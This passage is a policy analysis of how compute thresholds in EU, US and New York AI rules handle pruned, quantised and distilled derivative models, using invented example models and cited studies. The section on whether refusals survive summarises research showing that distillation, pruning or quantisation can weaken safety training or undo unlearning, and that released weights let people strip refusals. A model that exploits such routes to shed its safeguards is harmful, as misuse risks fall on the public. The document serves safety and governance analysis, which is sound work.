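The first premise is well supported for the abilities a developer tries to keep, but the evidence comes mostly from small parent models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, so its derivatives had little advanced scientific ability to lose. In the same study, larger models generally withstood pruning and quantisation better. The study didn't test programming. How well these percentages would apply to a model like P is uncertain.

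### Dangerous abilities

No published study appears to directly compare a parent model with its pruned or distilled derivative on hazardous knowledge or cyberattacks. Developers may have reported such comparisons in the safety documents they release with their models. For now, the second premise rests on indirect evidence, which is mixed.

Wang and Bagci (2026) give one reason to expect losses in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including two pruning methods and a quantisation method, and tracked which answers disappeared first. Among facts that the intact model knew, those with rare answers tended to disappear before those with common ones. For questions about countries' capitals, for example, how well an answer survived had a correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and capital appeared together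 in a large body of training text.

Knowledge useful for making weapons is often specialised, so pruning might remove it early. But Wang and Bagci did not test this or include distillation, which can restore some of what the model lost. Their results on the order of loss apply only to short answers, because the order was less consistent in longer tasks. Multi-step reasoning also became more fragile under pruning, so a model that can no longer plan a long cyberattack might still answer questions about individual steps.

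A derivative can also be more dangerous than tests of its parent suggest. Some developers use unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone then quantises the model to 4 bits, as measured by multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. If P had passed its assessment because of unlearning, a quantised copy might not pass. Whether pruning has the same effect is an open question.

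Pruning can also make a model safer if the developer plans for it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose developer steers hazardous knowledge into particular blocks of neurons. The developer removes those blocks before public release and keeps the full version for authorised users. In that case the public model would be much less dangerous than the full model's training compute would suggest.

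### Whether refusals survive

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a derivative can lose this training while keeping much of the original model's ability. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much of the original's performance a derivative kept and how much of its safety score. The safety score measured how well a model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Results on ordinary tests were therefore almost no help in predicting whether a derivative's safeguards still worked.

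Pruning can damage a model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because that ability may depend on a small part of the model. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reports that removing a few critical neurons can substantially weaken safety training. Nvidia's pruning method scores neurons by their response to ordinary text, so it could remove some that matter mainly when a request is harmful.

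Developers can reduce this risk. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gradually removed the critical neurons during fine-tuning, so the model learned to refuse using other parts. In tests on four models, this cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that keeps the parts of a model that matter for refusals. It gave refusal rates up to 50% higher than another method that used the same amount of compute to run.

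Pruning can even make a model less harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed weights that models used to produce harmful answers. Models with safety training then refused more often, while models without it refused less often.

A compressed model can appear to refuse a request when compression has only damaged its ability to answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a compressed model's output often looks like a refusal but makes no sense. A test that searches for typical refusal phrases could count this output as safe behaviour, and further training could restore the model's ability to answer without restoring its refusals.

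Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already had safety training and trained each on a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers, while also training it to match a larger model's probabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a safety test.

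| Student | Before training | After distillation | After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

Distillation made all three students less safe, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen's safety as much. On another test, the success rate for Gemma rose from 16% to 51% with distillation and to 53% with ordinary fine-tuning. Further training of any kind may therefore cause much of the damage. The experiment updated only a small set of added weights, so full training could give different results.

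The format of the training examples also affected the outcome. The figures in the table are for examples with the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Without those markers, distillation raised Qwen's rate by only 0.1 points and Llama's by 17.6. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the student's format. But when Llama's student used the markers and its teacher did not, the rate rose to just 13.4%, so the cause is less clear than they suggest.

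*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary chat models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher, and its results are mixed. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the chat models, and gave toxic answers slightly more often. But they protected private information better. In one kind of attack, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models.

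Training on a teacher's refusals does not reliably transfer its caution. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three student models became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's refusals. The researchers then removed borderline refusals from the data and trained the students again. Compared with before any distillation, jailbreaks succeeded 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points less often on two of the students, but 7 points more often on the third. All three also became worse at arithmetic.

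Safety data from a model other than the teacher can sometimes make a distilled model safer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety when a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was trained on safety data from a Qwen model, although its reasoning got worse.

Refusals in distilled reasoning models may also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 and found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of its reasoning largely determined whether it would comply. The researchers suggest that the student may have learned the form of R1's deliberation without its full function, but they did not test this directly.

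These results make it unsafe to assume that a derivative has its parent's safeguards. They also show that developers can preserve or rebuild refusals. Model B's developer would have to build them in deliberately, because B starts from random weights and has no earlier safety training to preserve.

### If the teacher was already assessed

The main argument that it doesn't matter is that a student seldom outperforms its teacher. If P's developer has tested P thoroughly, regulators may learn little more from testing a student. There are exceptions, such as the student that outperformed its teacher on logic puzzles, but the argument is reasonable for broad ability.

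How much we can infer about B from P's result depends on why P passed. If P could not help someone make a biological weapon even with its refusals removed, B probably can't either. But if P had the knowledge and passed because it refused to share it, or because its developer monitored users, the result is much weaker evidence about B. A student model can learn the ability without the refusals, and another company may release the student without monitoring.

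Models A and B are also cheaper to run than P. Each needs a tenth of the compute per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about ten times as many attempts at a task. At 4 bits per parameter, either model would take up 50 gigabytes and fit on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, while P would take up 500 gigabytes and need at least seven chips. A smaller model with slightly less ability could therefore be more useful than the original to some attackers, especially for tasks where they can try repeatedly and check the result.

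Open release makes the difference greater. P's developer can suspend a customer or change P's safeguards as long as it keeps the weights private. Once a developer publishes the weights of a derivative, people can keep copies and remove its refusals. An assessment of P as a monitored service would not cover a derivative released this way.

A second argument is that the derivative's developer is often covered already. This is convincing for Model A if P's developer also made A, because EU and New York law then both apply to A. It is less convincing for Model B, because New York imposes no duties for that model. If the company keeps P private and publishes B's weights, fewer legal safeguards apply to the model that outsiders can misuse.

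Even so, the company has already had to think about P's risks, and a regulator knows whom to ask about B. The gap is therefore smaller when one company makes both models than when an outsider makes the derivative.

### A filter that misses derivatives

Supporters can also accept that thresholds miss some models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, defends the kind of two-stage system that Heim and Koessler propose, in which the threshold only selects models for testing. It argues that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If models at one level of compute prove harmless, regulators can raise the threshold.

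The alternative is to test many more models, most of them harmless. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Few small developers could afford full tests for dangerous abilities. Other possible filters also have problems. The number of users, for example, is known only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

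Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds, but it too sees a continuing role for them, partly because the most advanced abilities will probably still come from the largest compute budgets. On this view, a threshold only has to identify models that deserve attention.

This defence works well for derivatives as long as the large models pass their tests, because regulators can reasonably ignore most models made from P if P has no dangerous abilities. Derivatives matter more when P has such abilities, and a threshold that counts only the compute used in their own training will not help regulators find them.

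Developers can also predict which models a threshold will miss. A developer with a strong enough teacher model can choose distillation partly because it keeps the counted compute low. This makes the threshold harder to defend than if it only missed the occasional model by accident.

In practice, a threshold meant as a first filter may become the only one. The AI Act allows the European Commission to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to work as the cutoff. The AI Office cannot tell from the Act's broad definitions which models to examine, and its staff cannot examine them all. Caputo was writing about reasoning models, but a distilled model below the threshold is in the same position. The Commission does not expect providers to notify it of such models, which supports his prediction.

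Others think thresholds will lose their value whether or not they cover derivatives. Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. It concludes that thresholds are useful only for temporary needs, such as getting the largest companies to discuss their plans with the government.

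If abilities spread to small models that quickly anyway, covering derivatives mainly gives regulators more time. That time could still be useful, for instance if software companies used it to fix security flaws before small models could find them. But the benchmark comparison probably overstates how quickly abilities spread, because a small model can match a larger one's test scores while lacking some of its other abilities.

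### Derivatives made by outsiders

The opposing arguments are weaker when the derivative's maker has no connection with P's developer. The maker may have no legal duties, and P's assessment does not require it to keep P's safeguards or avoid the uses that P's developer prohibited.

If P's weights are public, an outsider can prune P to keep chosen abilities and release a model that is cheaper to run and easier to share than P. But the outsider can also fine-tune P directly to weaken its refusals, which may cost much less than making Model A. A rule aimed only at pruned models would therefore leave much of the risk from open weights in place.

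If P is closed, an outsider can still collect the text it generates through an API. This is often legitimate. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, told US senators in April 2026 that AI companies routinely distil their own models and that academics often use distillation in research. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that use another company's model to build a competitor.

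OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published allegations of this kind in 2026, as Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. OpenAI's appeared in a letter to a House committee, Google's in a report on security threats and Anthropic's in a post on its website. Anthropic, whose account is the most detailed, alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models.

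Those figures come from Anthropic, which also decided which interactions counted as attempts at distillation. All three US companies concluded that the activity broke their terms of service, but that is their own reading of their contracts, not a court's finding. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but says public information does not show how much it has helped them. She doubts that it is the main reason they have kept close to US companies. It is also unclear whether the Chinese companies coordinated their efforts or had government help.

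The evidence is firmer for some other ways of obtaining AI technology. In January 2026, a US court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Stealing a model's weights would also give a company much more than distillation can. Toner says distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and describes it as one part of a longer training process, often used to produce training data.

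The interactions Anthropic alleges would still provide enough data for substantial training. If they averaged 500 tokens of output, they would contain 8 billion tokens, as many as Model C's developer uses. DeepSeek trained R1's students on 800,000 samples, a twentieth of the number of alleged interactions. Generating 8 billion tokens with a model of P's size would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A compute threshold would therefore not reveal such a campaign even if it counted every operation used to generate the text. Anthropic says it detected the activity on its own service.

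Distillation through an API probably transfers some dangerous abilities more easily than others. A closed model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives the student little text to learn from on that subject. But it may answer millions of ordinary questions about programming and mathematics, and those skills can also help with cyberattacks. The student's base model may also have knowledge that the teacher would refuse to share. Tests of the teacher cannot establish what the student can do, because the teacher's developer may never see the base model or the finished student.

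## Choosing a rule that covers derivatives

A rule-writer who wants to cover derivatives can change what counts toward a threshold, lower the threshold, or rely on something other than compute. The table applies the main designs to the three invented models, assuming a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a different outside developer for each model, and a count that includes the compute used to run P as the teacher.

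| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the compute behind inherited weights | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Add the teacher's training as well | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cover every student of a covered teacher | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Apply a threshold ten times lower to a derivative's new compute | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Set the threshold at a third of the parent's compute | Not covered | Not covered (no parent) | Not covered |
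| Cover students of a covered teacher that cost over $5 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Put duties on the developers of covered models | Only if P's developer makes it | Only if P's developer makes it | Only if P's developer makes it |
| Test capabilities | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

### Inherited compute and inherited status

A rule that adds the compute behind inherited weights requires a developer to know how much compute the parent took. The rule covers Model A, but also many harmless models. P's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would count towards a copy that a hospital tuned to summarise patient records, and towards a version pruned so heavily that it had lost most of its abilities. A developer can avoid the rule by distilling P into a model that starts from random weights, as B's developer does.

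Heim and Koessler object that requirements based on cumulative compute have no empirical basis, because scaling laws describe pre-training. They also consider the exact measurement method unimportant, since the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for small omissions, but Model A's total changes more than 100-fold depending on whether P's training counts.

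Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would cover Model B too. But if the teacher alone exceeds the threshold, the total does as well, so there is no need to calculate it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a simpler rule, in which a student has the same duties as any covered model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the teacher was never released. The student's developer then needs to know only whether the teacher is covered. The simpler rule doesn't cover a student whose teacher is below the threshold, even if their combined compute exceeds it. If a teacher took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and its student 5 × 10^25, only adding the two would cover the student.

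The proposal applies to students, so it covers Model A only because P is also A's teacher. If A had been retrained on ordinary text without a teacher, as Sheared LLaMA was, the rule would not apply. A better version would cover models made from a covered model's weights or outputs.

Either version would also cover a hobbyist who tunes a small model on a few hundred of P's answers. Setting a minimum amount of teacher text would exempt the hobbyist, but developers could stay just below it or conceal where their text came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check whether someone used distillation to stay under a threshold.

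### A threshold ten times lower

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold for reused models by the amount of compute that reuse saves. They estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to tenfold, which would give thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the US and 10^24 in the EU. The lower thresholds would also cover student models whose teachers are below the ordinary threshold.

The tenfold figure rests partly on a confusion between size and compute. The reasoning is that if a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, it can take ten times less compute to develop. But training compute depends on tokens as well as parameters. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters takes a tenth of the compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens, and it takes as much as the teacher if it trains on ten times as many.

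Models A and B are both a tenth of P's size. A's new compute is about 115 times less than P's training compute, and B's is about 4.6 times less, including the compute for running P. Neither ratio measures how much ability the student keeps. The relevant comparison for setting a threshold is between the compute needed to reach a given ability with a teacher and without one.

Some of their other evidence does measure savings at equal performance, but it comes from reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. One agent matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another set of experiments, reusing earlier agents cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match the earlier agent, but only by a factor of 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it.

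Using the 2.5-fold saving from their language-model results instead would set the thresholds at 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The choice changes the results for two of the invented models:

| New compute, including teacher inference | US, tenfold (10^25) | US, 2.5-fold (4 × 10^25) | EU, tenfold (10^24) | EU, 2.5-fold (4 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 1.04 × 10^24 | Under | Under | Just over | Under |
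| Model B: 2.6 × 10^25 | Over | Under | Over | Over |
| Model C: 1.7 × 10^22 | Under | Under | Under | Under |

No single factor can be right for every student, because the advantage of distillation shrinks as the training budget grows.

The lower threshold also means that a small change in training data could decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP on text written by people. Adding a few thousand answers from another model could make the model count as reused and put it over the US threshold. Even flagship models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 are trained partly on other models' text, so the lower threshold could apply to most large models. Developers could avoid it by hiding small amounts of distillation that regulators have little reason to care about.

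### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose counting fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The aim is to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. Their figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's loss to its size and training data. They estimate that loss varies by about 1% by chance, so a drop of 2% is statistically significant. With C for compute, their calculation is

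loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

new compute / old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% lower loss therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula leaves out the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is never fully predictable. The Chinchilla law includes this part, and the exponent of 0.15 applies only to the rest of the loss.

The omission has a large effect. If half of a model's loss were irreducible, a 2% drop in the total would require a 4% drop in the rest:

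0.96^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.31

That takes 31% more compute. If the irreducible share were 80%, the rest would have to fall by 10%, which would take twice the compute. Corrected for the irreducible share, their method therefore gives a figure above 15% that varies by model.

The law also describes pre-training, in which a developer can divide extra compute between a larger model and more data, whereas fine-tuning keeps the size fixed and uses specially chosen data. A detectable change in loss is also not the same as a new ability. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute drastically improved performance on practical tasks.

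Their example doesn't follow from the rule. They write that, with the 15% rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the US threshold of 10^26. But adding 15% to such a model brings it to only 1.7 × 10^25. Its developer would need another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the original training. The smallest model that 15% more compute would put over the threshold is

10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP

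The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of the threshold itself, which may explain the mistake. Their estimate that the rule would affect fewer than ten developers relies on the same figure. They are right, however, that the rule would spare small organisations. Fine-tuning that both exceeds 15% and brings the total to 10^26 takes at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $13 million at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP.

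The rule also leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could receive another 10^25, bringing its total above 10^26, but the added compute would not count because it is less than 15% of the original.

### Other tests relative to the parent

A relative test, like the EU's one-third test for modifiers, can also be used to decide who has duties. It requires only the parent model's compute and the modifier's records. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several such tests. It lists the advantages of a compute test as being fairly easy to measure and probably targeting the developers with the most resources. The main disadvantage is that a compute test misses changes that use little compute but increase risk.

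The EU's test misses both Model A and Model C, and may not cover anyone at present. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, under the AI Office's assumptions, no existing modification would make the modifier subject to the duties for systemic-risk models.

A relative test on its own can also cover models that hardly matter. Heim and Koessler mention Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Swift would pass almost any relative test, but an absolute compute minimum would exclude it.

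A rule could depend on the type of change rather than on compute. For example, it could apply when someone alters the model's weights or its safety features. A rule about weights would cover A and C, and one about safety features would cover anyone who removed P's refusals. But such rules don't account for the size of the change, can be too strict, and go out of date as techniques develop.

### Costs, developers and capabilities

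A minimum training cost excludes cheap derivatives, as New York's original $5 million clause would have done. To apply it, a developer needs only its own bills and an agreed way to price compute. But a cost test narrows a rule if models must also exceed the compute threshold, and broadens it if exceeding either threshold is enough. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the final version of California's SB 1047 required a model to exceed both.

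*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that a rule cover any model that exceeds either a cost threshold or a compute threshold. Otherwise, a developer could stay under a compute limit by using human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or under a cost limit by using machine-written data, which is cheap but takes a lot. When a developer buys a teacher model's outputs, the price is also easier to audit than the compute used to generate them.

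A fixed cost floor covers fewer models as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that each year a dollar's worth of hardware will perform about 1.3 times as many operations as the year before. At that rate, Model B's own training would cost about $4.6 million a year later, down from $6 million. It would then fall below a $5 million floor, although the model would be equally capable.

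The law can also place duties on developers, requiring a company that has trained P to assess every model it makes from P, whatever that model's own compute. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or model families, because testing several near-identical models separately is often impractical. Regulators would need to know which companies own or work with each other. The rule would unnecessarily cover some weak models from large companies, and would miss models that outsiders make from P unless it defined the developer to include formal partners.

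A capability test could cover A, B and C without anyone tracing their history. It could also exempt a pruned model that had lost P's dangerous abilities. But capabilities are harder to measure than compute, and usually can't be measured until training is finished. A developer could also get around the test by adding an ability afterward, so the rule has to require retesting after significant changes. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 combined a compute threshold with a capability standard. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered any trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect performance similar to that of a 10^26 model from 2024. This might have covered a strong student, but the developer would have had to predict how well distillation would work.

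### Chains of students and multiple teachers

Suppose another developer uses Model B to teach a 10-billion-parameter Model D on 2 trillion tokens. D's training takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and running B takes 4 × 10^23. Its total depends on how many generations count:

| What counts | Model D's total |
|---|---|
| D's training and running B | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| Also B's training, including running P | 2.7 × 10^25 |
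| Also P's training | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A rule that covers only direct students of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss the students of those students, so a company could avoid it by training an intermediate model. A rule that covers every later generation would eventually include very weak models. Lowering the threshold tenfold with each generation isn't a good solution either, because the US threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^23 after three generations.

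A better rule would pass covered status from each model to its derivatives until one clearly fails to reach a set level of capability. Student models are usually somewhat less capable than their teachers, so most chains would end after a few generations. Each developer would have to tell the next one that the model has a covered ancestor.

When a student model has several teachers, a rule-writer has to choose between adding the teachers' compute together and counting only the largest teacher's. For example, a student might need 6 × 10^24 FLOP and have two teachers trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each. The total for all three models is 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the US threshold, while the total for the student and one teacher is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under it.

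When a model has several teachers, the largest teacher's training compute is probably a better guide to the model's capability than the sum, because teachers trained on similar text learn many of the same things. In Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment, using ten networks as teachers instead of one took about ten times the compute but raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Teachers with different specialities could add more, but a capability test would measure that gain better than the sum of their compute.

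Weighting each teacher by its share of the student's training text would be a mistake. P generated about 0.05% of Model C's training text, including the text used to train its base model, but P's text may account for much of C's improvement in the skills its developer wanted.

### Secret teachers and public data

If a teacher's compute is secret, Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate it from context and the market price of compute. Suppose C's developer paid $10 per million tokens for P's text, or $80,000 in total. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, $80,000 buys about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If P's provider doesn't sell below cost, generating the text took no more compute than that. The true figure is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate is about seven times too high, but it still shows that counting the compute used to generate the text brings C nowhere near a threshold.

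The price of the text gives little information about the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute for comparison. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, a range that includes the US threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

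A strong argument for having a student model inherit its teacher's status, rather than adding the teacher's compute to the student's, is that the student's developer wouldn't need to know the teacher's compute. The teacher's developer knows whether its model is covered, and a regulator could publish a list of covered models without revealing their exact compute. The student's developer would then only have to check the list.

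For public datasets, the rule needs a limit based on what the developer knows. Much recent web text comes from chatbots, so a rule covering any use of P's output could apply to almost every new language model. The rule could instead apply only when a developer generates or buys P's text, or downloads a dataset whose documentation names P as a source. This would exempt accidental use but reward developers who avoid asking where a dataset came from. Casper and colleagues' proposal for itemised, auditable accounts would make such avoidance harder, because developers would have to justify each exemption.

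### Openly released parents

Under Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources, P's training would not count toward Model A's total if another company had released P openly. The total would fall from about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.0 × 10^24. The exemption also covers open datasets. The exception for a developer's own recent releases might cover only the previous six months, in which case a company could release P, wait seven months and then prune it without counting P's training.

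The loss may be acceptable in that case, because P's developer had duties for P and anyone can already use it. The remaining concern is that Model A is cheaper to run and may have lost P's safeguards. Imposing a full set of duties on everyone who modifies P would be excessive. It would be more proportionate to require a short notice and a check of the derivative's safeguards before publication, at least for derivatives that many people are likely to use.

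Casper and colleagues don't settle what to do when an open model had already passed a threshold before someone developed it further. They suggest regulators might want a second, lower threshold for the additional work, like SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 operations. That figure is far too high for pruning, since Model A's new compute is only a thirtieth of it.

### How many more models

Forecasts of model counts mostly leave out derivatives. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 how many notable models, such as highly cited or state-of-the-art ones, would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It counted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 came from further training of V3. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts counts up to 2028 for thresholds from 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP and also excludes modified models.

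| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's projection |
|---|---|
| By 2026 | 10 |
| By the start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| By 2028 | 80 |
| By 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

DeepSeek published six distilled students of R1. If each of the 80 models projected for 2028 had six students, a rule covering the students would add 480 models. Most would probably come from companies that already had duties, so the number of developers covered would grow much less.

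Parent models with open weights could add far more models. If 8 of the 80 parents were open and each had 1,000 modified versions, a rule that counted inherited weights would add 8,000 models, many of them from small developers. These figures are illustrative assumptions, but 1,000 versions per parent is plausible because Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models at the end of 2024.

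The EU threshold covers more parent models. A list by Epoch AI that appears to end in mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be above it. The list includes Llama 3.1 405B, an open model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but not its variants. If everyone who modified that model had to count the compute used to train the weights they inherited, every variant would be over the threshold.

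Lowering the threshold for reused models to 10^24 would cover more models than the 33 above 10^25, but fewer than the 324 or more that Epoch AI counted above 10^23. Pistillo and Villalobos expected this to affect few developers, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 by the end of 2024. But they concede that the number of developers could grow because distillation is cheap. For example, a team of six made Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

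A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the number of parents manageable. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. But new derivatives would soon fall below such a threshold. If P were the largest model, Model B's compute, including teacher inference, would be more than a tenth of P's. A year later, at Epoch AI's projected growth of 4.6 times a year, the threshold would be 5.5 × 10^25, and a new model like B would be well below it.

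### Matching the rule to its purpose

Whether a drawback matters depends on the rule's purpose. Capability tests are a poor trigger for notice before training, because there is no model to test yet, but they can be used before release or export. Compute is better for early notice. Erben and colleagues propose notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. For Model A, that commitment may come only weeks before the model is finished, so a government that wants early warning should ask P's developer about planned derivatives.

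For safety testing, regulators can use inherited status to identify candidates and a short capability test to rule out most of them. This follows the view, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds across the literature, that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but are not a complete system of regulation.

Export controls need regular revision. US controls in the 1990s defined supercomputers by operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A US statute should state explicitly that the agency may define derivatives and update the numbers, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*.

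A compute rule is unlikely to reveal that someone is collecting P's text, so detecting this is mainly up to the company that sells access to P. Ansari discusses extending customer checks from chip rental to model access, although sellers would have to apply them to huge numbers of small, automated requests. Such checks would not help once P's weights are public.

| Purpose | Most suitable design | Invented models it would cover | Main weakness |
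|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice to government | Compute threshold for new runs, plus a duty on P's developer to report planned derivatives | All three if P's developer makes them; normally none from outsiders at 10^26 | Outsiders can work unnoticed |
| Safety testing before release | Status inherited through weights or outputs, then a short capability test | All three go through the short test; only capable ones need full testing | Depends on honest records of where text came from |
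| Export control on weights | Inherited compute for models that contain a controlled model's weights; capability test for other students | A; B and C if capable enough | Needs frequent updates and reliable tests |
| Holding large companies responsible | Duties on the developer for everything it makes from a covered model | All three if P's developer makes them | Misses outsiders |
| Sparing small developers | Inherited status with a cost floor | B | Misses cheap derivatives, and more of them as prices fall |
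| Overseeing changes to open models | Short notice and safeguard check for widely used derivatives | A if P is open, and C because its base is open | Hard to enforce against anonymous releases |
| Detecting unauthorised distillation | Customer checks by the company that sells access to the teacher | C, and other students trained on text bought from P | Does not work for open teachers |
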